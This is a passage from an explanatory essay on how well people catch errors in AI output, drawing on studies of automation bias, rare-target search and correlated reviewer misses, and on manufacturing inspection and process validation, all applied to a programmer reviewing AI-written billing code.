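Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant checked three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand for signs of injury or disease, first using the images alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among the students, 4.3 among the qualified radiographers and 4.8 across the whole group.

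Students also reported changing their minds more often, after 33% of the AI's verdicts compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers. But when the AI was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13 points, slightly less than the 14.7 points the qualified radiographers gained. If the students had only been more open to advice, their gain should have been larger, so this suggests that they were worse at deciding when to follow the AI.

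The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, so the results for wrong advice depend on the other nine. The difference in how often the two groups changed their minds was statistically significant, but the differences in their accuracy were not. Even the qualified radiographers were right only 57% of the time before they saw any AI feedback, little better than chance. Many participants viewed the images on their phones, which may have kept the qualified radiographers from using much of what they knew.

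The drops are also far smaller than in the mammography experiment. One possible reason is that the participants had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own. Another is that the AI happened to fail on examinations that people found easier. Without help, the qualified radiographers were right 69% of the time on the examinations the AI got wrong, but only 51% on those it got right.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a larger contrast, but it rests on very few decisions. In the study, 21 clinicians and medical trainees each read four children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, an AI system underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had finished their medical training were right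 67% of the time, and the trainees were never right. When the suggestion was right, the trainees were right 69% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had finished training.

Leroy and colleagues conclude that experience protects clinicians from automation bias but may also lead them to dismiss good advice. The statistical test supports some difference in pattern between the groups (p = 0.031). But the 0% is based on four decisions and the 67% on six. Only two of the children's records came with a wrong AI suggestion, and in one of those the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The AI suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who saw its suggestion accepted it. This case is a poor test of diagnostic knowledge because a careful reader could have found the answer in the record without any.

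Finishing medical training may also be a poor measure of expertise in autism. Without the AI, the trained clinicians were right in 68% of their decisions and the trainees in 65%. If the trained clinicians really were better at resisting wrong suggestions, this may have been more because they trusted their own judgement than because they knew more about autism.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors for three of the cases. The physicians who received the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately.

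The trial assigned the errors at random, so it gives good evidence that they caused the harm. It also shows that a medical degree and a course on AI are not enough to prevent that harm. Every participant had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also didn't test whether physicians would do better if they learned where this particular model tends to fail, as the programmer has learned to check the invoices in yen.

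In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments with radiologists, moderately experienced participants resisted wrong output slightly better than inexperienced ones. These results don't show that a little domain knowledge is worse than none, though it could be if it makes reviewers confident before it makes them accurate. Even the least experienced participants were doctors, so neither experiment tested people with no domain knowledge.

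The danger is more plausible for knowledge of AI, since a short course might convince people they can spot errors that they can't. To test this, researchers would have to compare people with no training, a little and a lot. The physician trial included only one level of training.

Participants in the autism study were no less sure of their decisions when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be weak evidence that she had caught the machine's mistakes.

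### Expertise or incentive?

People doing their own jobs may resist wrong output because they know more, or because they care more about the result. Ziadeh and Knoche raise this possibility in their survey of experiments on AI systems that explain their advice. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

In five of the studies that found bias, the participants were crowd workers paid to do short tasks online. They judged matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with relevant training did a task outside their usual work, such as medical students sorting articles by topic. In the remaining three, experts did a task from their own jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no bias also had experts doing familiar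 work.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly. Crowd workers often want to finish quickly because they earn more that way. But a lack of knowledge could explain the pattern just as well. A crowd worker who knows nothing about reoffending could not catch the machine's error even if she tried hard. The medical students had little stake in how the articles were sorted and little practice at sorting them. Many of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than judgements about the present.

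The experiments with radiologists help to separate the two explanations, because beginners and experts took part under the same conditions. No patient depended on either group's answers, yet the beginners followed wrong output more often. Unless experts take such tests more seriously, their knowledge must explain some of the difference. The lack of consequences might still explain why even very experienced radiologists followed so many wrong suggestions about mammograms. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias.

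Accountability can also make a reviewer defer to the machine. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that the possible legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up whatever the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. If the programmer's company blamed her for wrongly overruling the AI system but never for approving its mistakes, she might likewise find it safer to accept a change she knew was wrong.

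A better test would vary the stakes within each level of expertise, for instance by paying half the beginners and half the experts for every correct verdict. If payment improved only the experts' accuracy, that would suggest that extra effort helps only people who know what to look for.

### Errors that outlast the machine

Reviewing a machine's output can also change what the reviewer believes is correct. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In three experiments, students and online participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Everyone had to pass a short practice test, so they had the domain knowledge they needed.

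Some participants then worked with a simulated AI that was usually right but always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten such samples, compared with 0.7 for people without it. Participants knew the rule and had just shown that they could apply it, but they still sometimes followed advice that plainly broke it.

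In the second experiment, people who worked with the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples. After the AI was removed, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had its help. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%.

The other half of the participants in the third experiment worked alone first and misclassified 7% of the critical samples. When they then used the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for people who had used it from the start, so practising without it had not protected them. Most participants in this experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

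Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have persisted because people needed time to start examining the samples carefully again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI's answers. The second explanation fits better with how participants classified samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had worked with the AI tended to classify these samples in the direction of its error, although it had never advised them on such samples.

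The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day. Participants had also known the rule for only a few minutes, and a specialist with years of practice may not give up what she knows so easily. A newcomer to the billing team is more like the participants. If she learns the work mainly by reviewing AI-written changes, she may mistake one of the AI's regular errors for the company's rule.

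Practice didn't protect people in these experiments, but forming a view of each case before seeing the AI's advice might still help. The experiments didn't test this, because even participants who had already worked through 40 samples alone saw the AI's recommendation together with each new one. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on the AI's advice more appropriately when they considered each case for themselves first.

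There is some evidence that experienced professionals become less skilled after working with a machine, though not that they copy its particular errors. Sánchez describes a study in Poland of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the colon with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some or all of the fall.

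## Does an earlier check make the next check better or worse?

When a colleague checks the billing changes first, fewer defects reach the programmer, but the colleague's approval also gives her a reason to expect none. In the earlier example, 1,000 changes contain 100 defects, and a colleague who catches 60% of them passes on 895 changes with 40 defects. If the programmer then catches 60% of those, 16 escape. If the approval makes her skim and she catches only 30%, 28 escape. If she approves everything unread, all 40 escape, the same number as with the colleague alone.

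Improving the AI system poses the same problem, because it also makes errors rarer. Psychologists have tested how people respond to rare errors, mostly by asking them to search images.

### When errors become rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers doing a simulated baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

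Many later experiments have found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets, usually in 2% to 5% of images, to one with targets in about half the images. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

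In signal detection theory, rarer defects raise the reviewer's threshold for objecting. Suppose the programmer has 895 changes that a colleague has already approved, and she becomes so reluctant to object that she rejects 1% of the good changes instead of 5%. In the simple model with two bell curves, her chance of catching a defect falls from 60% to 33%. She wrongly rejects 34 fewer good changes and misses 11 more defects, so she makes fewer mistakes in total. This is an improvement unless a missed defect does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection. Missing a wrong invoice may well do that much harm, and missing a cancer certainly does.

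Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. Clinical work may differ from a test in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers specially selected the cases, so the 30% doesn't measure how many cancers the hospital misses. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled.

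In one exception, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions did not lead to more misses, even among novices, but suggests the task may have been too easy to show the effect.

One kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. In a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items, players spotted only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had little practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain part of the difference. A programmer who rejects changes for rounding errors every day might still miss the one change a year that bills a closed account.

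### What reduces these misses

Some misses are motor errors. Someone who has pressed the "nothing here" key fifty times in a row may press it again just as she notices the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says this motor response bias explains the effect in some circumstances. In simple searches, people who could take back their last answer corrected many of these misses, but the effect persisted in harder searches of luggage X-rays. An "undo" button would therefore help a programmer who clicks "approve" too quickly, but not one who never saw the error.

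Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Programmers seldom learn within a minute whether an approval was correct, so many laboratory experiments may overstate the effect for them. But mammographers don't usually get immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they still missed more cancers there.

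Feedback helps when it makes errors seem more common. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection, which was to break up long stretches without feedback with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also led to more false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without making them better at seeing one. Feedback that exaggerates how many targets people have missed has a similar effect.

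Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found more of the rare targets when finding them earned a higher reward, although how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

Training as a radiologist or an airport screener doesn't seem to remove the effect. This is not surprising if the cause is partly lapses of attention, because a reviewer who is thinking about something else can miss an error she knows how to recognise. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which 10% or 50% of the images had a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

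### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In the searches described so far, people had nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who watched an automated system for failures, some of them while also doing other flight tasks by hand. When people had other tasks, they were worse at noticing failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The experiment gave the first evidence that automation complacency harms performance. It also indicates that the programmer is more at risk if she reviews changes in the gaps between writing her own code than if she sets aside an hour only for review.

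Complacency of this kind seems easier to prevent than misses of rare targets. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives the example of occasionally handing control back to the operator. The equivalent in code review might be to have the programmer write an occasional billing change herself, but the evidence comes from flight tasks and doesn't show that this would work.

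### Do people try less when the machine is better?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check against each applicant's test results. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications came with feedback so that recruiters could learn to use the AI, and the main results cover the other 32.

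| Recruiter's help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the better AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The clearest effect on effort was therefore that the weaker AI slowed people down. Those recruiters clicked to open parts of an application about as often as the others, so they may have spent the extra time thinking rather than gathering more information.

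The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. The difference in the share of correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account in which recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than even those without AI, but they actually scored about two points higher, though that could also be chance.

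The recruiters' larger failure was overruling good advice. Copying the better AI would have scored 85%, eleven points more than the recruiters who worked with it. Even recruiters whose AI was always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations, though they knew it was almost always right. Reviewers who overrule a machine this often and still don't beat it are judging poorly when to intervene, as well as making too little effort.

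Dell'Acqua's theory is still useful for thinking about review. In his model, a person checks the machine only if the chance that it is wrong justifies the cost of checking. Suppose reviewing a code change takes $5 of a programmer's time and catches 60% of defects, and each defect caught saves $100. At a defect rate of 10%, the average review saves $6, which is more than it costs. If a better AI system cuts the defect rate to 5%, the average review saves only $3, so the programmer stops reviewing. The number of defects that escape from 1,000 changes then rises from 40 to 50.

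The programmer would be right to stop checking if each defect cost only $100 in total, because the company would lose $1,000 to the ten extra defects and save $5,000 in review time. But reviewers stop too early when they bear less of the cost than the company or its customers do. If a wrong invoice costs the company $1,000 and the programmer faces only an awkward conversation, she will stop checking long before she should.

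### Why two checks are worth less than they seem

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 16% will get past both. This is correct if their checks are statistically independent, so that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the second to catch. Usually it is harder. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is:

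m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the result for independent checks. The second adds the errors that both reviewers miss because their misses are correlated. For two reviewers who each miss 40%, the square root is 0.24. A correlation of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points, so the pair misses 28% of errors instead of 16%. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same errors, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

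*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people miss the same target twice. The researchers showed people displays of 18 or 36 letters and asked whether there was a T among the Ls. Every display appeared twice, in random order. With 18 letters, people missed 41% of the Ts the first time and 36% the second time. They missed 20% both times, whereas they would have missed 15% both times if the misses were independent. The correlation between the two misses was about 0.22. The researchers estimate that roughly 80% of the misses in these displays were random, so a second look would have a fair chance of correcting them.

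This result is encouraging for double checking, but a T is easy to recognise once found, while recognising an error in code may require knowing a rule that the reviewer doesn't know. Two programmers who learned billing from the same colleague may both not know that some refunds must include sales tax. If one missed an error of that sort, the other would almost always miss it too.

Separate checks also miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment that mixed easier and harder targets. People missed the same kind of target on both presentations in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. The excess came especially from the harder targets.

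The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how much this could matter when people check a machine's answers. Participants missed 18% of the errors that looked like spelling slips and 69% of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of each, and two reviewers with these miss rates check it without contact. Each would miss 43.5% of the errors on average. If their misses were independent, 19% of the errors would get past both. Instead, 25% would, because the first reviewer catches most of the slips and leaves mostly errors about rules, which the second is also likely to miss.

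The second reviewer in this example catches 42% of the errors that reach her, although she would have caught about 57% of those in the original batch. She is just as careful as before, but her colleague has already found the easy errors. From the two figures alone, a manager might think she was relying on her colleague. Researchers who study people working after an earlier check can confuse these two explanations unless they test reviewers on the same planted errors with and without that check.

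Seeing the first reviewer's verdict can make the second even more likely to miss the same errors. If the programmer knows that a senior colleague has approved a change, she may explain away a line that would otherwise have worried her. An independent check, in which she doesn't see the colleague's conclusion, removes this influence. It doesn't remove the effects of shared training or hard cases, so the two miss rates still can't simply be multiplied.

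### Can a second checker make things worse?

People sometimes do less because they know others share the task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. For example, a colleague who reviews a change first may leave the difficult refund rules to the programmer who reviews it next, while the programmer assumes the colleague has already dealt with them. Each may be unaware that the other is doing less.

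If a second checker cannot overturn the first checker's rejections, adding one can lower the total number of errors caught only if the first checker becomes less careful. A second checker who approves everything catches no additional errors, but the first checker's rejections still stand.

If two reviewers both become less careful, each has to get a good deal worse before the pair catches fewer errors than one careful reviewer. For example, if a careful reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors, two reviewers whose misses are independent do worse than that only if each catches less than about 37%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 48%, and a drop from 60% to 48% is much more plausible.

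Adding a second check is more likely to increase misses when a reviewer working alone would be careful. Suppose the prospect of a second check affected mammographers as much as the rarity of cancer seemed to, raising the share of cancers each missed from 12% to 30%. Two readers whose misses were independent would together miss 9%, still fewer than the 12% missed by one alert reader. But if the correlation between their misses were above about 0.14, as it was in the letter searches (0.22), the pair would miss more than the alert reader.

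This calculation shows that the claim could be true, but there is little evidence that it usually is. In experiments by Wolfe's group, having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets, but it did not reduce it either. In another experiment, teams searching simulated baggage X-rays made far fewer errors than individuals. Wolfe and colleagues also note that double reading, in which two experts examine the same scan, clearly reduces missed findings in European radiology. To test diffusion of responsibility directly, researchers could tell half the reviewers that another check would follow and the other half that their decision was final, then compare how many planted errors each group caught.

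### When a lighter review is justified

A company can reasonably spend less time on review if it has good evidence that few defects reach the reviewer. If a lighter review catches 30% of defects instead of 60%, it misses three more defects per 1,000 changes when 1% of changes are defective, and 30 more when 10% are.

The evidence has to be a measured error rate, not a long run of approvals. If someone who knows the right answers tests the AI system on 300 changes and finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate on such changes is below 1%. Manufacturers use a formal version of this approach, called process validation. A colleague's approval seldom gives comparable evidence, because most companies have never measured how many errors their reviewers miss, and the number may change when reviewers are rushed.

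The source also has to stay the same after the test. If the supplier replaces the model behind the AI system, or the company rewrites its instructions, the old error rate may no longer apply, and a light review is a poor way to find out. The company could still fully review a random sample of changes. If the defect rate rose from 1% to 10%, a reviewer who catches 60% of defects would find about three in a sample of 50 changes, instead of one defect in every three or four samples.

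Finally, the changes have to resemble those in the test. If all 300 test changes concerned monthly subscriptions, a change to annual contracts should get a full review, and nobody should tell the programmer reviewing it that the AI system's error rate is below 1%.

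## How do manufacturers decide when inspection can be trusted?

Before a company lets its programmer skim the billing changes, it needs to know how often the AI system makes mistakes and how many of them she would catch. Manufacturers have measured similar rates for decades. They test inspectors on parts already known to be good or defective, and they test the production process so that they can rely less on inspection.

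### How accurate are inspectors?

In the Sandia experiment on parts for nuclear weapons, See had 82 inspectors examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, if they inspected 1,000 parts of which 100 were defective, they would reject 85 defective parts and 315 good ones, and 15 of the 600 parts they passed (2.5%) would be defective.

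The 85% is therefore less impressive than it looks. In the simple signal detection model with two bell curves, inspectors with the same ability who wrongly rejected only 5% of good parts would catch about 41% of the defects. Such strictness may make sense for a nuclear weapon, but a programmer who sent back a third of all sound changes would slow work down severely.

Accuracy also depended on the type of defect. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), an early presentation on the experiment, gave preliminary figures ranging from about 10% to 90%, although the plan was to train every participant to 90% accuracy before the test.

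The experiment also tested whether inspectors know which of their verdicts to doubt. A second inspector re-examined the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. This was neither effective nor efficient in the full results, although early results had suggested it might help. One likely reason is that re-examining only those parts can't correct mistakes the first inspector felt sure about.

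See compares her 85% with an "industry average of 80%", a figure that people in manufacturing often repeat as a general rule. Many credit it to Joseph Juran, one of the founders of modern quality management. In an online forum thread, *100% Inspection*, a quality manager who posts as RCW asked other practitioners where Juran had said it. Some repeated the claim, but nobody named a page or a study. One thought the original study concerned complicated circuit boards and wouldn't apply to checking whether refrigerators had their red paint. Lean Journey's blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* credits Juran with 87% instead.

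If two inspectors each find 80% of defects and their misses are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will find a given defect. Another reply in the thread multiplied 0.8 by 0.8 and concluded that the two would find only 64% of defects, but that is the chance that both find the same defect.

See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, cite a different source, a 1975 book edited by Drury and Fox, for error rates of 20% to 30% on complex tasks. This puts 80% at the favourable end of the usual range, and that range covers very different kinds of work. They give a minimum error rate of one in a thousand, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject decisions, but also cite studies of liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye seeps into surface cracks, where detection was only around 50%. A manager could reasonably start from 80% for an untested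 inspector, but the true figure for the task might be far from it.

### Testing an inspector on known parts

For pass-or-fail judgements, manufacturers use *attribute agreement analysis*. Inspectors judge a set of parts whose condition experts have already established, and then judge the same parts again in a different order, without seeing their earlier verdicts. Suppose one inspector judges ten bad parts and ten good ones twice each:

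| Her two verdicts on a part | Bad parts | Good parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both times | 7 | 1 |
| Rejected once, passed once | 2 | 1 |
| Passed both times | 1 | 8 |

She rejected bad parts in 16 of 20 judgements, so her estimated detection probability is 80%. She rejected good parts in 3 of 20, so her false rejection rate is 15%. She changed her mind about three parts, which suggests lapses of attention or an unclear standard. The two parts she got wrong both times suggest she misunderstands the standard or can't see the flaw, so looking more carefully may not help. With only ten bad parts, her true detection probability could easily be below 60% or above 90%.

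Agreement alone is weak evidence that inspection is accurate, because an inspector who passed everything would agree with herself every time. Two equally able inspectors can also disagree because they use different thresholds for failing an item. BSI's British standard on pass-or-fail inspection covers this case in an annex on signal detection theory.

Sometimes the standard is at fault. Pharmaceutical Technology (2010) describes a company whose inspectors rejected stoppers over spots so small that supervisors couldn't see them even when the inspectors pointed them out. The company decided to ignore spots below a certain size and gave every inspector a reference card. Within one shift, the share of stoppers reported as spotted fell back to between 2% and 5%. The card raised the inspectors' threshold, which was an improvement if the smaller spots were harmless.

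### Which cracks can an inspector find?

Long cracks in metal are easier to find than short ones, so a single detection probability describes an inspection poorly. Engineers who test parts for flaws without damaging them (non-destructive testing) therefore give inspectors cracks of many sizes and fit a *probability-of-detection curve*, which shows how the chance of finding a crack rises with its length. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) explains how to analyze tests in which the inspector either finds each flaw or misses it.

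The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes such a test of twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines. Each searched for 117 cracks around the rivets of test panels and found between 22 and 77. Eleven of them reached a 90% chance of detecting a crack at lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches, depending on the inspector. The twelfth reached it only at 0.91 inches. Many of the cracks were smaller than manufacturers and airlines expect anyone to find, so the totals don't mean that airlines miss most dangerous cracks.

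Two of the best inspectors had nearly identical curves, but at 382 places where a false report was possible, one wrongly reported 2 cracks and the other 40. The second was far more willing to call something a crack. In practice, a more sensitive instrument would check each report, so the false ones would waste time but do little other harm.

Inspectors who did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on another. Most had more trouble finding flaws than judging them. The time inspectors spent on the cracked panels didn't predict how well they did there, although those who were slower across all ten tasks in the experiment tended to do better overall. An airline would therefore learn more by testing its inspectors on the job in question than by timing them.

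Engineers often reduce the curve to one number, the flaw size for which they have 95% confidence that an inspector finds at least 90% of flaws. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to demonstrate it. The inspector must find all 29 cracks of the same size in a set that also includes unflawed parts.

Requiring an inspector to find all 29 cracks limits the chance that a poor inspector passes by luck. An inspector with exactly a 90% chance of detecting each crack would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of finding them all, and a worse inspector would have a smaller chance. With 28 cracks, the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

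Even good inspectors often fail the test. An inspector who finds 95% of such cracks would pass only 23% of the time, and one who finds 99% would pass 75% of the time. An employer can't fix this by letting people retake the test until they pass, because an inspector who finds only 90% would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

An inspector who called every part cracked would pass a test that included only cracked parts. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for such tests, therefore covers unflawed sites and false calls as well as flaws.

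For common methods, NASA publishes flaw sizes that most trained inspectors should be able to find, so not every inspector has to take the test. Engineers then design spacecraft on the assumption that a flaw of that size is present in the worst possible place. Some of these sizes come from a study in the early 1970s, in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 cracks.

Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data fifty years later and found that inspectors had been less capable than the published crack sizes implied. The 1970s experimenters had etched the metal with chemicals, which made many cracks easier to see, and had included no unflawed parts. NASA had used the sizes successfully in many programmes without the problem coming to light.

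Even if the detection rate is correct, an inspection that finds nine flaws in ten can lower the risk at most tenfold, so much still depends on other safeguards. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares the detection rate with the US requirement that commercial aircraft keep the chance of catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour.

### Validating the process

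Some products can't be fully inspected. The sealed pouch around a sterile surgical instrument has to keep bacteria out, but measuring the strength of a seal means pulling it apart, so the manufacturer can't test every pouch. It relies instead on process validation, using documented tests to show in advance that its sealing process reliably makes strong seals.

Many countries legally require this for medical devices. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the industry's international quality standard, requires manufacturers to validate any production process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" afterwards, meaning that faults would appear only in use. The US Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated the 2016 edition of this standard since 2 February 2026. The earlier US rule required validation when later inspection and testing could not "fully" verify the results. The current wording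 explicitly covers outputs that a manufacturer could verify but doesn't.

In a typical validation, the manufacturer of the pouches goes through these steps:

1. It writes down how strong a seal must be, how it will measure the strength and how many pouches it will test.
2. It checks that the sealing machine is properly installed and that its instruments are accurate. The industry calls this installation qualification.
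3. It finds the range of temperatures, pressures and sealing times that gives good seals, and tests pouches made at the extremes of that range. This is operational qualification.
4. It makes several batches under ordinary conditions, with its usual staff and materials, and tests samples from them. This is performance qualification.
5. It approves the process, keeps the records and monitors the machine's settings during production.

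If a manufacturer tests 299 pouches and finds no weak seals, it can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the seals are strong enough, by the same reasoning as with the 29 cracks and the 300 billing changes.

The result holds only for the process the manufacturer tested. A new supplier of plastic film or a different heating element could weaken the seals, so clause 7.5.6 also requires criteria for *revalidation*, repeating some or all of the tests after a change. The same clause requires manufacturers to validate software they use in production before its first use and, where appropriate, after changes to it.

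*First-article inspection* is a narrower test of a new process. An inspector takes an item from the first production run and checks it against every requirement in the design. The aerospace standard, AS9102, calls for a full or partial repeat after events such as a change of design, process or factory, or a two-year break in production. The inspection can reveal that someone misread the drawing or set up a drill in the wrong place. But one correct part doesn't show that later ones will be correct, so manufacturers also validate the process.

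### What a sample guarantees

A factory that buys bolts may not have time to check them all and may have no control over how the supplier makes them. It can use *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector examines a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Most of the bolts in an accepted batch therefore go into use unexamined. Velaction's *100% Inspection*, an entry in a consultancy's glossary, contrasts acceptance sampling with a safety net that catches individual faults.

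Suppose the inspector takes 80 bolts from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if she finds no more than two defective. The chance of acceptance depends on the batch's defect rate and on how many of the defects in the sample she recognises. The figures below assume she never rejects a good bolt.

| Defective bolts in the batch | Chance of acceptance if she catches every defect in the sample | Chance if she catches 80% |
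|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 97% |
| 2% | 78% | 86% |
| 5% | 23% | 37% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% |

The plan accepts nearly all batches with 1% defects and rejects nearly all with 10%. But even with a perfect inspector, it accepts almost a quarter of the batches with 5% defects, which contain 500 bad bolts each. Acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular batch is good.

If the factory checks every bolt in the rejected batches and replaces the bad ones, the plan guarantees that the long-run average defect rate of the bolts it uses can't exceed about 1.7%, however bad the supplier is. This assumes that inspectors catch every defect in both the samples and the rejected batches. Ordinary inspectors miss some, so the true limit is higher.

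W. Edwards Deming, a statistician influential in postwar Japanese industry, argued that companies shouldn't depend on mass inspection for quality. Inspectioneering's *The Inspection Paradox* (2020) quotes him citing Harold Dodge, a pioneer of acceptance sampling: "You cannot inspect quality into a product." A bolt is already sound or defective when an inspector sees it, and rejecting it doesn't improve the next one. The article adds that inspection still has value as assurance for the buyer.

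Deming also objected to sampling on statistical grounds. Suppose 2% of the bolts a stable machine makes are defective. One sample of 80 may contain four defective bolts and another none, but that difference is due to chance, and the bolts left in both batches have the same 2% defect rate on average. The plan would reject 22% of batches, even though they are on average no worse than the ones it accepts.

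For a stable process, Deming recommended checking either everything or nothing. If checking a bolt costs k₁ and letting a bad one through costs k₂, the factory should check every bolt when the defect rate is above k₁/k₂ and none when it is below. At 10 cents per check and $5 per escaped defect, the threshold is 2%. If the inspector catches only 80% of defects, it rises to 2.5%, because each check prevents less harm. The reasoning is the same as in Dell'Acqua's model of the reviewer's effort, except that here the factory decides based on its costs, not the inspector based on hers.

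Skipping inspection is safe only while the process stays stable, and inspection is a poor way to confirm this when defects are very rare. At one defect per million parts, an inspector would have to examine a million parts on average to encounter one. Drury explains in his part of the paper by See and colleagues that manufacturers instead monitor measurements of the process. Engineers call this *statistical process control*. If the average width of a bolt starts to drift, manufacturers know, before they have found any defects, that defects will become more common.

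### How far the comparison with AI-written code holds

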